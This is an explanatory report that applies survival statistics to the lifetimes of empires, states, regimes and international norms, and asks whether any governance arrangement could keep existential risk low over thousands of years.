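# How long states, constitutions and international regimes last, and whether any governance could keep existential risk low for millennia

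## How long governance would have to last, and how lifetimes are measured

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible loss of most of humanity's potential. People who study it worry most about human-made technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Knowledge of how to make these technologies is hard to destroy. If they stay available, keeping the risk low requires a protective arrangement, meaning a set of institutions, run by humans or AI, that holds the risk down for as long as it works. A ban on a pathogen, for example, protects people only while someone enforces it. Evidence on how long such an arrangement could work comes from the long record of lifetimes of states, constitutions, treaties and international organisations, which statisticians have good tools for analysing.

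### Why the fall in risk has to last

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, cites both figures as examples of pessimism about this century. Pessimists often also accept the time of perils hypothesis, under which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the next few centuries. Writers usually trace this idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

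In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) consider only extinction risk and separate two claims in the time of perils hypothesis. Few people dispute the first, that the risk is higher now than ever before. The second, that it will fall drastically and permanently, is more controversial, and the case for a vast human future depends on it. Jebari and Adler point out that a constant risk of one in six per century adds up to 84% over 1,000 years. If a protective arrangement removed all of that risk for three centuries and then failed, the risk over the same 1,000 years would still be 72%.

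Ord calls lasting safety existential security, a condition in which risk is "low and stays low". The Effective Altruism Forum post *what is existential security* gives two ways to meet this condition. Yearly risk can trend downward indefinitely, or it can be extremely low and roughly stable. Even a very small yearly risk makes a catastrophe close to certain if it persists for long enough. Thorstad's model similarly requires risk to be very low once the perilous period is over.

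Lasting safety may not need a lasting institution. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries, mostly for reasons that have little to do with government. For example, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop pathogens, and settlements in space would survive a local disaster. Someone would have to run the detectors, but no particular government would have to survive to do it. Shulman also lists the same AI police systems enforcing a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, which does depend heavily on a lasting institution.

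Thorstad doubts the general optimism. Technology made the present dangerous, and future technology will probably be far more powerful, so by the same reasoning future risk might be higher. He also finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today, or their successors, will exist millions of years from now. How much institutional lifetimes matter therefore depends on how far Shulman's technical fixes fall short.

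### Hazard, survival and the basic numbers

Survival analysis is the statistics of how long things last before some event ends them. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces its engineering branch to nineteenth-century insurance companies. The two main quantities are the hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that an institution ends, given that it has lasted until then, and the survival function, S(t), which is the share of institutions still existing at age t. Each can be calculated from the other, as *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains. If H is the sum of the hazard over all the years to age t, then S(t) = exp(−H).

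In the simplest case, the hazard h is constant, so the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = exp(−ht) and the mean lifetime is 1/h. Such lifetimes, like those of radioactive atoms, are memoryless, so an institution 500 years old is as likely to end next year as one founded last year.

Samuel Arbesman found a mean lifetime of 220 years for a set of 41 empires, as Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports. If institutions have the same mean lifetime and a constant hazard, that hazard is 1/220, or about 0.45% a year, and half of them end within about 152 years. About 1.1% last 1,000 years (exp(−1,000/220)), and about 2 in 10^20 last 10,000 years (exp(−10,000/220)).

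The same calculation can also give the mean lifetime needed for a chosen chance of survival. For a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, which is short compared with the futures Shulman has in mind, the mean lifetime m must satisfy exp(−10,000/m) = 0.9. This gives m = 10,000/0.105, or about 95,000 years, more than 400 times Arbesman's mean. Even a 50% chance requires a mean lifetime of about 14,400 years.

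These figures are for a single arrangement. Protection might instead depend on separate arrangements for pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI, with disaster following if any of them failed. When independent parts must all work, their chances of survival multiply, according to the NIST handbook. If lifetimes are memoryless, the hazards therefore add, so each of the three arrangements would need a mean life three times as long as a single arrangement would.

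### Hazards that change with age

Real institutions may well not be memoryless, since new ones can be fragile and old ones can decay. The usual next model is the Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which λ sets the time scale and k the shape. As Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the hazard falls with age when k is below 1, is constant when k is 1, and rises when k is above 1, as in ageing. Clark and colleagues give the medical examples of patients recovering from surgery, whose hazard falls, and leukaemia patients, whose hazard rises.

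If the mean stays at 220 years, changing only k gives very different results for old age. The last column drops the 220-year mean and gives the mean a new institution would need.

| k | Hazard with age | Share reaching 1,000 years | Share reaching 10,000 years | Mean life needed for a 90% chance of 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rises | 0.025% | Under 1 in 10^114 | About 40,000 years |
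| 1 | Constant | 1.1% | 2 in 10^20 | About 95,000 years |
| 0.5 | Falls | 4.9% | 7 in 100,000 | About 1.8 million years |

If the risk of ending falls as an institution ages, many more institutions reach a great age, but the figures in the last column get much worse because so many end early. A protective arrangement would have to survive that early period. Researchers disagree about which pattern fits historical states. One study, described on the website Resilience, found that the risk rose over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off.

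Some lifetimes are heavy-tailed, meaning that the survival curve falls more slowly than an exponential and very long lives are much less rare than in the memoryless case. Heavy tails produce the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) works through several versions, including one in which something already t0 years old has a chance t0/t of reaching age t, so its median remaining life always equals its present age. On that rule, a 220-year-old institution has a 22% chance of reaching 1,000 years and a 2.2% chance of reaching 10,000, far higher than the memoryless figure of 2 in 10^20. But an institution would have to be 90,000 years old to have a 90% chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

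A population's hazard can fall with time even if each member's hazard stays constant. Ord considers a population whose members have constant hazards spread evenly from zero to some maximum. The fragile members tend to end first, so the hazard of the remaining group falls roughly as 1/t. This makes it harder to learn from very old institutions, since they may have lasted because they were sturdy from the start or had a sheltered position, rather than because of anything they did later.

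The mechanism also requires some hazards to be arbitrarily close to zero. If every institution faces some minimum hazard, the Lindy effect eventually fades and the curve becomes exponential. If that minimum is 1 in 1,000 a year, an institution of any age has at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Ord similarly advises caution about extreme tails, because the effect may hold only within a limited range of ages.

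Age alone is a weak guide to how much longer something will last. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed that, if an observer has no reason to think the present moment is special, there is a 95% probability that a thing's remaining life is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. For a 220-year-old state, that range runs from under six years to nearly 8,600. Ord reports that about 94% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day Gott's paper appeared fitted the rule. But he also shows that estimates of this type are well calibrated for human lifespans, even though the risk of death rises in old age. The rule's success with leaders is therefore no evidence that political institutions become safer as they age.

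### Lifetimes that have not finished

Any list of institutions includes some that still exist, so their full lifetimes aren't yet known. Statisticians call this censoring. A fair estimate has to account for it, because leaving the survivors out discards what may be the longest lifetimes, and counting them as if they ended today also makes lifetimes look too short.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate counts each institution only for the time it was observed. At each age when an institution ends, the analyst calculates the share of those still under observation that survive past that age, then multiplies these shares together. Here are five hypothetical institutions, two of which still exist.

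| Age | What happens | Number at risk just before | Share that get through | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A ends | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 90 | B ends | 4 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 120 | C still exists; observation stops | 3 | no change | 0.60 |
| 200 | D ends | 2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 300 | E still exists; observation stops | 1 | no change | 0.30 |

C counts as a survivor at ages 40 and 90 and then leaves the group at risk, so D's end removes one of two institutions. The resulting estimate is that 30% of institutions last beyond 200 years. Counting only the three that have ended would give a mean of 110 years, with none lasting beyond 200. Treating C and E as if they ended today would raise the mean to 150. If lifetimes are memoryless, the right estimate of the mean is the total number of years observed divided by the number of endings, which is 750/3, or 250 years. There are no data past age 300, and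 Clark and colleagues warn that the tail of a survival curve is often too uncertain to interpret.

Standard methods for estimating survival from censored data require that censoring carry no information about what happens next. Using today's date as the cut-off mostly meets this condition. But a kingdom whose chronicles stop in the middle of an invasion probably ended soon afterwards, so an analyst who treats it as an ordinary censored case will overstate survival. Omitting short-lived states that left no writing also makes the estimate too high.

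The more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability, which the NIST handbook calls a paradox. Under the memoryless model, ruling out a mean shorter than 95,000 years with 95% confidence would take about 285,000 institution-years with no institution ending, equivalent to watching 57 independent institutions for 5,000 years each.

### What has to survive

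These calculations depend on what counts as an ending, which NIST leaves to the analyst. For example, an inspectorate for laboratories working on dangerous pathogens might still exist in name after its visits have stopped. Its founding treaty might remain in force while governments turn the inspectors away. Or governments might abolish it and give its staff and duties to a new body the next day, so that the work continues under a different name and legal form. Only continuity of function, meaning that the same job continues to be done, reduces existential risk.

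Most lifetime data record how long a particular institution lasted, rather than how long its function was performed. The political scientist Rein Taagepera observes that few states or empires have lasted a thousand years, and that when empires collapse, entities with a different name, identity and geographical focus take their place. A dataset may count this as an ending even if the successor still collects the same taxes and guards the same roads. The dates of a state can therefore understate how long a function lasted, or overstate it if the state keeps its name but stops performing the function.

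According to NIST, a hazard rate strictly applies only to the first failure of a system that is not repaired. For repairable systems, engineers measure how often failures occur. A series of protective institutions, each replacing the last, would be a repairable system. Its safety would also depend on the length of the gaps between institutions, since a few years without inspection may be enough for a catastrophe that no successor can undo.

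*Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera 1997) covers 5,000 years of political entities, which is about as far back as writing goes but only half of the 10,000 years in the calculations above. Nearly all of that record comes from societies without any technology able to end humanity, since nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. Their institutions faced different dangers from those a protective arrangement would face, and when they failed, other people were left to rebuild and record the failure. No dataset can contain a failure that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to record it.

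## Lifetimes of premodern states and empires

Historians have dated the rise and fall of several hundred premodern states, enough for statisticians to test whether a state's chance of ending depends on its age. Several studies found a constant hazard, meaning that old states were no more likely to end than young ones, but the largest study found that the hazard rises for about two centuries and then levels off. The results depend heavily on how each dataset defines a state and its beginning and end.

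### Studies that found a constant hazard

Samuel Arbesman's 2011 study, the source of the 220-year mean used above, covered 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their durations range from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia to 1,000 years for Elam, in what is now Iran. An exponential curve fits the durations well. Discover reports that Arbesman accepted that more complex equations would fit more closely, but the exponential needs only one parameter. Later empires in the list lasted no longer than early ones and, if anything, slightly less long, with a correlation of −0.23 between date and duration.

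The durations come from Rein Taagepera, who measured areas in historical atlases. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, Taagepera (1978) counted from when an empire first reached 80% of its stable maximum area to when its area had fallen to 50%, rather than from founding to fall. Egypt's New Kingdom reached 80% around 1500 BCE and fell to 50% around 1000 BCE, which gives 500 years. The Hittites of Anatolia created their Old Empire around 1650 BCE and collapsed around 1190 BCE, but their duration by this measure is only 130 years because their empire was small for most of that time. Taagepera treated two empires in the same place as distinct if the gap between them exceeded 30% of the first one's duration, a threshold he called rather arbitrary.

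Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated Arbesman's test on 168 empires from the past 5,000 years, including a few modern ones such as the Third Reich. Their mean lifetime was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 that an exponential distribution with that mean would give. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a fitted curve, gave a p-value of 0.71, far too high to reject the exponential. Ciliberti notes that a high p-value doesn't prove the model is right. The standard form of the test is also too lenient when the curve's mean is estimated from the same data, as it was here.

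Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* estimates a constant hazard of 0.35% a year from an earlier list of 87 civilisations dated between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE. That implies a half-life of about 198 years, although the chapter gives 82. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, a second chapter on civilisations of the same period, concludes instead that the hazard rises with age. Harper's results are therefore weak evidence for either a constant or a rising hazard.

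In *The Lifespan of Civilizations* (2023), the futures researcher Anders Sandberg also concluded that societies do not age. As Harper describes Sandberg's view, a society changes its surroundings as it develops, and the changed surroundings put new pressures on it. Risk can therefore increase over time even though age itself does no damage.

Studies of rulers give similarly mixed results. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood, Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg, examines the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, or a hazard of about 7% a year. The team also ran two tests of whether this exponential pattern came instead from mixing several kinds of lifetime.

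The evidence from Roman reigns is more mixed. *Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution* (2016) reports that several tests rejected the exponential distribution for the reigns of 76 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius I. Leaving out those before Nerva, who came to power in 96 CE, reduced the sample to 53 and made agreement with the distribution more common. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020), which also includes Byzantine emperors, identifies a change in risk after 13 years of reign. All these data measure rulers' time in office, and a state can survive many changes of ruler, so they provide little evidence about how long states last. They do show how much a conclusion about ageing can depend on where the analyst starts and ends the list.

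### The dataset that found ageing

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then stabilised. They used 324 states from MOROS (Mortality of States), a dataset that the collapse researcher Luke Kemp built with Oscar Rousham. They found the same pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of historical societies that archaeologists and historians maintain (Kemp, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, BBC, 2025).

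The agreement between the two analyses is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share sources. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) lists Seshat among its main sources, along with Taagepera's surveys, a four-volume encyclopedia of empires and the Correlates of War Project, which covers states after 1815. An error in a shared source could appear in both analyses.

The full version of MOROS contains over 440 states, from 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a group of central institutions that use coercion to rule the people of a bounded territory and take resources from them. To qualify, a polity needed an apparatus able to impose rules, authority that did not rest on one ruler's charisma, and continuous control of more than a single city. Kemp also considered how far experts agreed, and left out 30 polities because their statehood was doubtful or their dates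 were too uncertain.

MOROS dates a state's beginning and end by significant changes in its form, function or sovereignty, as historians usually place them, with no numerical threshold. When sources conflicted, Kemp and Rousham entered the lowest and highest credible dates. A state termination can be the collapse of government and economy, but also Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that brought a new dynasty to power in China. Changes of dynasty count because the dataset follows accepted chronologies, which often divide history by ruling family. Kemp marked these cases so that analysts can separate them.

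A stricter coding, which Kemp proposes as the next step, would treat a state as ended only after an event such as a prolonged loss of sovereignty. Rome would then survive the end of its republic, and some successive Chinese dynasties would merge into one state, so there would be fewer, longer lifetimes. The stricter coding is a fairer comparison for a protective arrangement if officials keep doing the same work under new rulers. The current coding is the better guide if each new dynasty replaces the officials or drops their work.

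Existing datasets already differ greatly on individual cases.

| State | Taagepera's list, used by Arbesman | Ciliberti's database | MOROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elam | About 1,000 years | About 2,000 years | Left out |
| Rome | 400 years near full size | Just over 1,000 years | Ends and restarts when the republic becomes an empire |
| Venice | Outside the period | Just over 1,000 years | Left out |

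Taagepera himself suspected that Elam appears so long-lived because information about its breakdowns is missing. Very long-lived states strongly affect the tail of a survival curve, so two teams could get different tails just by treating these three cases differently.

### Testing the disagreement

Sample size explains part of the conflict. Suppose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with k = 1.2, which makes the hazard about 58% higher at age 200 than at age 20. A standard test on 41 lifetimes would miss this trend about two times in three, so Arbesman's result is compatible with moderate ageing. With 324 lifetimes, the test would almost always detect the trend. Ciliberti's result is harder to explain by sample size, because a test designed to detect such a trend would usually succeed with 168 lifetimes, although the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is less sensitive.

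A second difference is that Taagepera measures an empire's lifetime from when it was near full size. This leaves out the years of growth, when Scheffer and colleagues found the lowest hazard. Arbesman's data, which come from Taagepera, therefore could not have shown a much lower hazard in young empires even if there was one.

But starting at the foundation creates the opposite problem. Atlases and encyclopedias of empires tend to include states because they became large or important, and a state has to survive for a while to do that. If every state had a constant hazard of 0.5% a year and needed 50 years to become notable enough for the list, no listed state would have ended before age 50, so young states would look perfectly safe. If the time needed varied from a few years to two centuries, the apparent hazard would rise smoothly for two centuries and then level off. Scheffer and colleagues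 found this same pattern, but in this example it appears even though the true hazard is constant.

Short-lived states can also disappear from the record because they left few documents. If historians missed half of the states that lasted under 50 years, a true hazard of 0.5% in those years would look like 0.27%. Only one empire on Arbesman's list lasted under 50 years, whereas a memoryless process with a mean of 220 years would produce about eight. This shortage is gone by 100 years, with 14 empires ended and 15 expected. For missing records to explain a hazard that rises for two centuries, historians would have to miss states that lasted 150 years more often than those that lasted 200. That seems unlikely for large states, but more plausible for small ones in regions with few written sources.

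Some of Arbesman's 41 durations appear to be rounded. Fourteen are whole numbers of centuries, about ten more than expected by chance if Taagepera had known them to the nearest decade. Rounding hardly affects the mean, but it bunches endings at 100 and 200 years, which makes it harder to tell at what age a rising hazard levels off. Some entries may also be wrong. In Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a historian with a special interest in ancient Persia points out that the English-language sources readily available in the 1970s were very Eurocentric. Later researchers appear to have reused the lists without checking whether every empire still belonged there.

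The choice of units can also make states appear to age. Suppose historians regard a state as ended only after two successive regimes have fallen, and each regime has a constant hazard of 1% a year. The state's hazard starts at zero, reaches 0.5% a year at 100 years and 0.67% at 200, and then approaches 1%. The BBC article reports that the observed rise in hazard remained when the team excluded dynasties, which makes family succession an unlikely explanation. This result does not rule out other differences in how historians group regimes into states.

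When some states are fragile and others robust, the average hazard falls with age because the fragile ones tend to end first. If half of all states have a hazard of 1% a year and half have 0.2%, the average is 0.6% at the start and only 0.33% after 200 years. Such a mixture therefore can't produce the rise in the MOROS data, and the hazard of individual states may rise more steeply with age than the average does. The mixture could produce the plateau, however, if each state's hazard kept rising while the fragile states dropped out.

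These tests leave ageing in the first two centuries plausible but unproven. The most serious rival explanation is that states had to survive for some time to enter the historical lists. To distinguish between the two, researchers would need a list of states identified from evidence dating from around their founding, such as charters, coins or neighbours' records, regardless of what happened to those states later.

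### After the first two centuries

The studies agree much better about older states. The 15 empires in Arbesman's list that lasted more than 200 years continued for another 208 years on average. This is close to the mean lifetime of all 41 empires, as a memoryless process would predict, though Elam accounts for a large part of the 208 years. Scheffer and colleagues also found a roughly constant hazard after 200 years.

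A levelled-off hazard means that a state's yearly risk of ending stays constant once it has passed 200 years. If that risk is 0.5% a year, for illustration, such a state has a 61% chance of lasting another century, about a 1 in 150 chance of lasting another 1,000 years, and about a 2 in 10^22 chance of lasting another 10,000. A person's risk of death, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to a press release from Washington State University, so hardly anyone lives far beyond 100. States have no such limit, and some persist for millennia, according to the summary of *The vulnerability of aging states*.

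Chinese dynasties may be an exception. Chi Xu, one of the study's authors, says in the press release that their lifespans had an upper limit of around 300 years over the past two millennia. If the hazard stayed at 0.5% a year from age 200, more than half of the dynasties that reached 200 would also pass 300. If the limit is real, the hazard for dynasties must keep rising after age 200.

The dispute about young states makes little difference to survival over millennia. Suppose the annual hazard climbs evenly from zero to 0.5% over 200 years and then stays there. The chance of reaching 200 years is 61%, compared with 37% if the hazard is 0.5% from the beginning. The chance of reaching any later age is also about 1.65 times higher, but the chance of reaching 10,000 years is still negligible. Survival over that span depends far more on the level at which the hazard settles and whether it ever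 falls.

### Possible causes of ageing

Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes. Kemp adds disease in crowded cities and conflict between elites. Testing these ideas would require data on wealth, soil or taxation, which a list of start and end dates does not include. The timing does narrow the possibilities, because a cause that explains the pattern has to build up over about two centuries and then stop getting worse, at least on average.

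Inequality can make a state fragile while its rulers still look secure. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that choose whether to accept the political order or attempt a costly rebellion. In the model, a little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can cause sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they checked how the model behaved as its assumptions varied. Extraction can contribute to this kind of collapse, since rulers who take more from the population enrich themselves and give others more reason to rebel.

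Elite conflict has a more definite timescale. In the simulations in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a state's elite grows until it has used up the opportunities open to it, and a political crisis follows. The earliest states start with small populations and last around 500 years before this happens, while their successors start with larger populations and last only about 200. Only 30% of the simulated states end this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest. But the largest empires all collapse from within, because few rivals can invade them.

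Environmental damage could act over similar periods if farming exhausts soils or woodland faster than they recover. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter popularized the argument about complexity, which holds that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and infrastructure, all of which need upkeep. Later additions bring smaller benefits, so the state has less to spare in a crisis. There is no obvious reason for either process to stop after 200 years. Either would fit the plateau better if states periodically abandoned exhausted land or simplified their administration. Similarly, Tim Lenton, a co-author of the study, says in the Washington State University release that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so.

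Culture may also drift, so that officials keep their posts but no longer pursue the purposes their posts exist to serve. This gradual change in goals is a form of value drift. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) cites research on premodern states whose governments had provided real benefits to citizens. Moral lapses among the leaders of these states eroded public confidence, after which revenue and services declined and corruption grew. These cases show that good government did not protect a state indefinitely, but they do not establish that leaders' standards decline at a predictable age.

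External shocks still matter under all these explanations. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, who co-wrote both Scheffer papers, regards droughts and other catastrophes as triggers that may or may not be effective, depending on a society's internal condition. If so, a drought that hits two states of different ages could bring down only the older one.

Visible decline is a poor guide to this kind of fragility. Ciliberti estimated the size of empires by counting the modern countries they covered. Empires that lasted longer than about three centuries shrank noticeably towards the end. Shorter-lived empires usually grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they fell.

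### Slower recovery before collapse

A more direct way to look for growing fragility is to measure how quickly a society recovers from a shock. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a sudden change, an effect called critical slowing down. In yearly data, each year then resembles the one before it more closely, and fluctuations become larger.

The 2021 Pueblo study looked for these traces in the south-western United States between about 500 and 1300 CE. Archaeologists had used tree rings to find the year in which timbers in Pueblo buildings were felled, so the researchers could measure construction by the number of trees felled each year. They removed the slow trend and calculated the similarity between successive years within a moving window, usually 60 years long. Similarity and fluctuations both increased before four of the five transformations in the record. In a comparison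 with 1,000 randomised versions of each series, the probability of such a run of increases by chance was 0.0038.

Drought alone does not account for these transformations. Conditions for growing maize deteriorated sharply at several times without a collapse, and at the end of one period construction declined before the drought arrived. Other evidence suggests that wealth differences and violence increased late in several of the periods, while large villages exhausted nearby resources. In most periods tree felling followed maize conditions more closely as time passed, so the researchers found little support for the idea that people had become set in their ways and ignored the weather. Unlike the earlier transformations, the final departure from the region in the late 1200s had no clear warning signs, and the researchers attribute it to climate and other outside pressures.

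Neolithic farmers in Europe are a second case. According to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, the population of most regions boomed after the first farmers arrived, then declined within a few hundred years. Scheffer and colleagues cite research that found signs of slowing before regional collapses that had no obvious connection to climate.

This evidence supports the idea that societies can lose resilience from within, but it is less conclusive about ageing states. Tree felling is only an indirect measure of people's commitment to their society, and the researchers identified the dates of collapse by eye. They also analysed only periods that ended in collapse, so their results do not show how often the same signs appear without a collapse following. Neither the Pueblo villages nor the Neolithic farming communities were centralised states like those in MOROS.

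### What terminations did to ordinary people

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that many terminations did ordinary people little harm, and that some left them better off. He uses "Goliath" to mean a large hierarchy whose rulers control labour and resources through domination. In his account, inequality sustains these hierarchies but also weakens them, as elites compete for wealth and power and the population becomes poorer. Part of the reasoning, given in the BBC article, is that many premodern states were predatory. By one calculation, the late western Roman Empire had reached three-quarters of the maximum possible wealth inequality. Even after a full collapse, many communities survived and some prospered.

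Other collapses were terrible for the people who lived through them. Mycenaean Greece lost its government and its writing, and its population fell. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* describes famine and killing at the end of Pueblo settlement in the region. Attackers killed at least 40 residents of the village of Castle Rock Pueblo. At Sand Canyon Pueblo, many people burned their homes before leaving, while the old and infirm stayed behind and scavenged for food.

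MOROS cannot yet show how common each outcome was, because it does not separate collapses from simple replacements of a ruling elite. Kemp also does not expect a modern collapse to resemble past ones. People who left a failing ancient state could often farm elsewhere, but a global collapse today would leave few places to go, and the states involved could have nuclear weapons.

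## State death and regime change since 1816

Between 1816 and 1945, recognised states disappeared about as often as the ancient empires on Arbesman's list. Since 1945, conquest of a whole state has become very rare, though the safety of states may depend on conditions they all share. Political regimes still tend to last decades rather than centuries.

### How often states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. According to Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), a state died every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as today. If that means about 65 states, the hazard was roughly 0.5% a year and the mean lifetime about 195 years, close to Arbesman's 220. Fazal's definition excludes revolutions and new dynasties, which can end a state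 in MOROS, so the modern hazard would be higher under MOROS's rules.

Fazal's original study, *State Death in the International System* (2004), used the Correlates of War list of states. Under the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), a state before 1920 needed a population above 500,000 and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France to be listed. After 1920, it needed either membership of the League of Nations or United Nations, or 500,000 people and missions from two major powers.

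These rules affect the count of state deaths. A country overrun in war stays on the list only while its government keeps at least 100,000 troops in combat. Belgium therefore stayed on the list throughout the First World War, but the Netherlands left it during the Second World War because its government in exile had fewer troops than that. It rejoined the list later.

The pre-1920 rule also omits many African and Asian polities that European powers later colonised. Fazal has since added those that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France (*State Membership in the International System*). Britain, for example, had treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and the lack of a mission often preceded an invasion. Leaving such states out makes the nineteenth century look safer than it was.

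According to Knowt's study notes on the 2004 article *State Death in the International System*, 50 of 202 states died, 35 of them violently. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, had about 2.4 times other states' hazard of violent death. Neither rival can convincingly promise to leave the buffer alone, so each has a reason to seize it first. For example, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and it vanished from the map for over a century. A state's own power and alliances made little measurable difference to its hazard of violent death.

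After 1945, a state's annual risk of violent death was 6% of its earlier level. If violence caused 70% of the earlier deaths, as in Fazal's count, the risk fell from about 0.35% to 0.02% a year, which implies a mean lifetime of nearly 5,000 years. Violent deaths since then include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975, and Fazal also counts the US occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq. States can still end by agreement, as East Germany and the two Yemens did in 1990.

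About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 were later restored. A restored state can resume its former functions, but the interruption lasted about five years for the Netherlands and more than a century for Poland. Even five years might be too long for an arrangement meant to keep existential risk low.

### Why conquest became rare

Fazal's main explanation is a norm against conquest, the shared standard that states should not take each other's territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted it after the First World War, and governments later wrote it into the UN Charter and the founding documents of regional bodies such as the Organization of African Unity. Some governments follow it from conviction and others from fear of war or punishment. Fazal's book *State Death* gives the United States a central part in imposing it.

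Nuclear weapons, the Cold War balance and trade may also have helped make conquest rare. Nuclear weapons made war between major powers far more dangerous, the superpowers could replace a hostile government without changing the country's borders, and trade let countries buy resources that they might once have conquered. Fazal accepts all three as reasons why the norm emerged when it did. If trade and nuclear weapons are the main reasons conquest became rare, it could stay rare even after the norm weakened, but if American power is the main reason, the risk could rise soon after a US withdrawal.

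Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) casts doubt on the norm against conquest as the main cause. Altman's new data on attempted conquests show that attempts to take whole countries declined, but seizures of small, thinly populated areas without a garrison did not. If governments objected to conquest as such, both should have declined. Altman concludes that governments avoid seizures likely to start a war, and that conquest changed because war declined.

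Lemke (2025), in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, studied only the developing world and did not find that recognised states there became safer after 1945. Territorial contenders, groups such as Somaliland that control land without international recognition, did become safer. This is odd if the cause is a norm between sovereign states. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. As Gleditsch points out in a review of Lemke's book, Lemke also counts some cases in which a territorial contender replaces a government, which a norm against conquest by foreign states would not prevent.

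Secure borders can also let a state survive after its government has stopped working. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, did not need a strong army to defend the country's borders, so he could concentrate on enriching himself. A protective arrangement has to keep functioning, so the survival of a state like Zaire would be of little use to it.

### The norm in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Fazal argued in *Conquests Are Back* that the norm against conquest was eroding, mainly through small seizures that provoke little response. The weak reaction to Russia's capture of Crimea in 2014 may have prepared the way for its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Azerbaijan faced few consequences for taking Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. If the norm fails, Fazal expects buffer states to be especially vulnerable, including former Soviet republics, Mongolia, Nepal, Bhutan and Kuwait. That August, the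 Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead described the norm as highly resilient because most states still accept the borders set after the Second World War. However, borders can stay unchanged for years after governments become less willing to defend them.

The war in Ukraine is the most serious test. *Crusade Against Norms that Prohibit the Use of Force* (2026), from the Italian research institute IAI, puts casualties on both sides at up to two million after four years. Russia had taken territory by then but had not conquered the country. The International Criminal Court cannot prosecute Russia's leaders for the crime of aggression. *Realities of War, Ideals of Law* (Manke 2026) introduces a debate on the special tribunal meant to do so.

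The United States has itself put pressure on the norm. President Trump at first refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, then ruled it out at Davos in January 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order*. Trump and NATO then reportedly agreed on a framework for a deal giving the US sovereign bases on the island. Gehring and Hadjigeorgiou (2026), in *Why US Sovereign Bases in Greenland Would Violate International Law*, argue that neither Denmark nor NATO could validly agree to such bases.

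Public opinion still shows some respect for the norm. After Israel seized Syrian territory in December 2024, Cavari, Efrat and Yair, in *Contemplating Conquest*, ran a survey experiment among Israelis. Respondents supported military control of the land more than civilian settlement or annexation.

### How long regimes last

A state can survive while its regime, the rules by which people gain and use power, changes completely. France has had two monarchies, an empire and four republics since 1816, yet it appears as a single state in the Correlates of War list for most of that time. France would have died several times under MOROS's rules.

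In *Persistence and Change in Political Systems, 1800–1971*, Gurr identified 336 political systems in 91 countries. Even if all 91 countries had existed throughout, each system would have lasted under 47 years on average within the period. With finer coding, there were more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories from 1789 to 2016, or under 24 years each by the same calculation. Gurr also found that fundamental political change was as common in Europe as in the Third World.

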